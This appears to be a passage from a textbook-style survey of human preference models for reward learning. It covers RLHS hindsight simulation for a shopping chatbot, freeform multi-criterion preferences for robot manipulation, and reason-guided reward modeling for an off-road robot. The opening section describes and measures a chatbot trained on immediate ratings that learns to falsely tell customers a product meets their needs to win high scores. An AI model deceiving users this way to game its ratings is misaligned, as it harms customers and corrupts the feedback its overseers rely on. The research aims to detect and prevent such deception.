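A labeller who rates advice immediately has to guess how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this in *RLHS* with *hindsight simulation*, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer shop and can see product features that the customer can't. If the customer needs an 8K television and none is available, the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely saying that one is, as long as the customer gives the rating before the television arrives. Bootstrapped return describes this problem well, because the lie raises the customer's estimate of future reward without improving the actual outcome.

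With hindsight simulation, a language model plays the customer, decides what to buy and is then told whether the product meets the requirement. An evaluator chooses between two interactions only after this. The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot can't gain by misleading it, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claims about the product.

For training, Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator too, with 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. They scored each customer's result as −1 if the purchase failed the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise up to 1 depending on the price. One chatbot trained on immediate feedback got an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score was −0.71. Training it on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the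 score to 0.18. When they used the smaller chatbot model itself as the simulator, the score was still 0.12.

They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific, using ten shopping scenarios and prepared replies. Each person rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before learning how the purchase had turned out, and again afterwards.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
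|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

(Liang and colleagues call the last row the regret rate, which has nothing to do with regret as a preference model.)

The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is direct evidence that showing real people the consequences changes how they judge a chatbot. The drop is about 0.85 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of rewording any question in the delivery world, although ratings and choices aren't strictly comparable. But the study doesn't show that *human* feedback given with hindsight trains a better chatbot, because people only judged chatbots that had already been trained. It also doesn't measure how closely people's judgements conform to a preference model.

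Hindsight simulation favours judging by outcomes. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators follow the logistic rule and see $N$ steps of consequences, the rewards they miss can change the difference between two returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Evaluators' choices therefore approach those of someone who judges by full return. This is partial return with nothing left out, and for two histories with the same start it matches change in expected return.

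The method doesn't match regret when chance matters. A chatbot that doesn't know a television's resolution could claim that it is 8K and happen to be right, and a person judging by that outcome would reward the bluff. The method samples many outcomes during training, so bluffing will be penalised if it often fails. But people who see only one outcome per comparison can still miss a rare disaster, as in the server example.

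Showing people several simulated outcomes for each option might solve this. In ten simulations, the reckless command and the careful method would typically each succeed nine times, but the reckless command's one failure would lose customers' data, while the careful method's would be harmless. If the simulator got the odds roughly right, most people would then presumably choose the careful agent without having to calculate regret.

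### Letting people say what was better

Robotics researchers have tried to get more information from each comparison by letting people say what they are judging. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show people two complete recordings and let them name their own criteria for comparing them, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness. People then choose the better recording on each criterion. A reward model learns a separate score for each criterion, and the robot learns to act on several scores at once.

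In one task, a robot moves toast to a plate with a spatula. One recording might show it using its fingers, which is unhygienic, while another shows it using the spatula properly but dropping the toast. A person who is asked which recording they prefer overall has to weigh the bad method against the bad result. With this approach, they can judge method and result separately and leave the weighing for later.

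For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of recordings and gave over 1,477 judgements under 41 labels. Each judgement took about 50% less time than an overall preference, because people watched each pair once and answered about five questions about it. On four real tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better on average than the next best method. Each method had 20 trials on each task.

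Some of the gain could come from having more labels. In simulation, Torne and colleagues also tested the single-preference method with the same number of comparisons as the new method. The new method still did much better at placing a nut on a peg quickly (throughput of 1.19 against 0.73). At rearranging objects, it succeeded 84% of the time against 79%, a difference within the margin of error.

Telling people which quality to compare doesn't determine which preference model they follow. A person comparing two robots for "safety" might look at whether anything broke or at whether the robot took risks, so a single label can still mix outcomes with decisions. The reward model adds up scores over each recording, so it assumes a version of partial return for every label. Torne and colleagues don't test whether people judge that way.

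The labels do show how an annotator's standards change. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first noted whether each fold happened, and later commented on wrinkles and alignment. A single overall preference for each comparison would show only that the annotator's choices had changed.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons in a more restricted form. People choose between two clips of a simulated off-road robot and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learns from 350 comparisons to predict both the choice and the reasons. The robot then trains on a mixture of this learned reward and the task's own reward. The study tried two weights on the learned reward, and the table shows the results for the larger one.

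| What the reward model learned from | Success rate | Choices in its favour, blind comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoother rewards | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoother rewards | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The last column averages the choices of three annotators who didn't know which robot was which. Adding reasons helped a lot in this blind comparison, but discouraging large or abruptly changing rewards helped more. Once the researchers had done that, adding reasons improved neither measure further. With the smaller weight, combining the two gave the highest success rate, at 78.3%, but the annotators again liked the robot about as much without the reasons.

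Nayak and colleagues don't measure conformance either, although their data could help do so. The simulated robot's movements involve chance, so regret and change in expected return can rank its clips differently. If people choose a clip where the robot crashed over one where it reached the goal, and tick "safe clearance" as their reason, they are probably judging how the robot drove rather than how the clip ended. A designer would still need to check that asking for reasons doesn't change which clip people choose.
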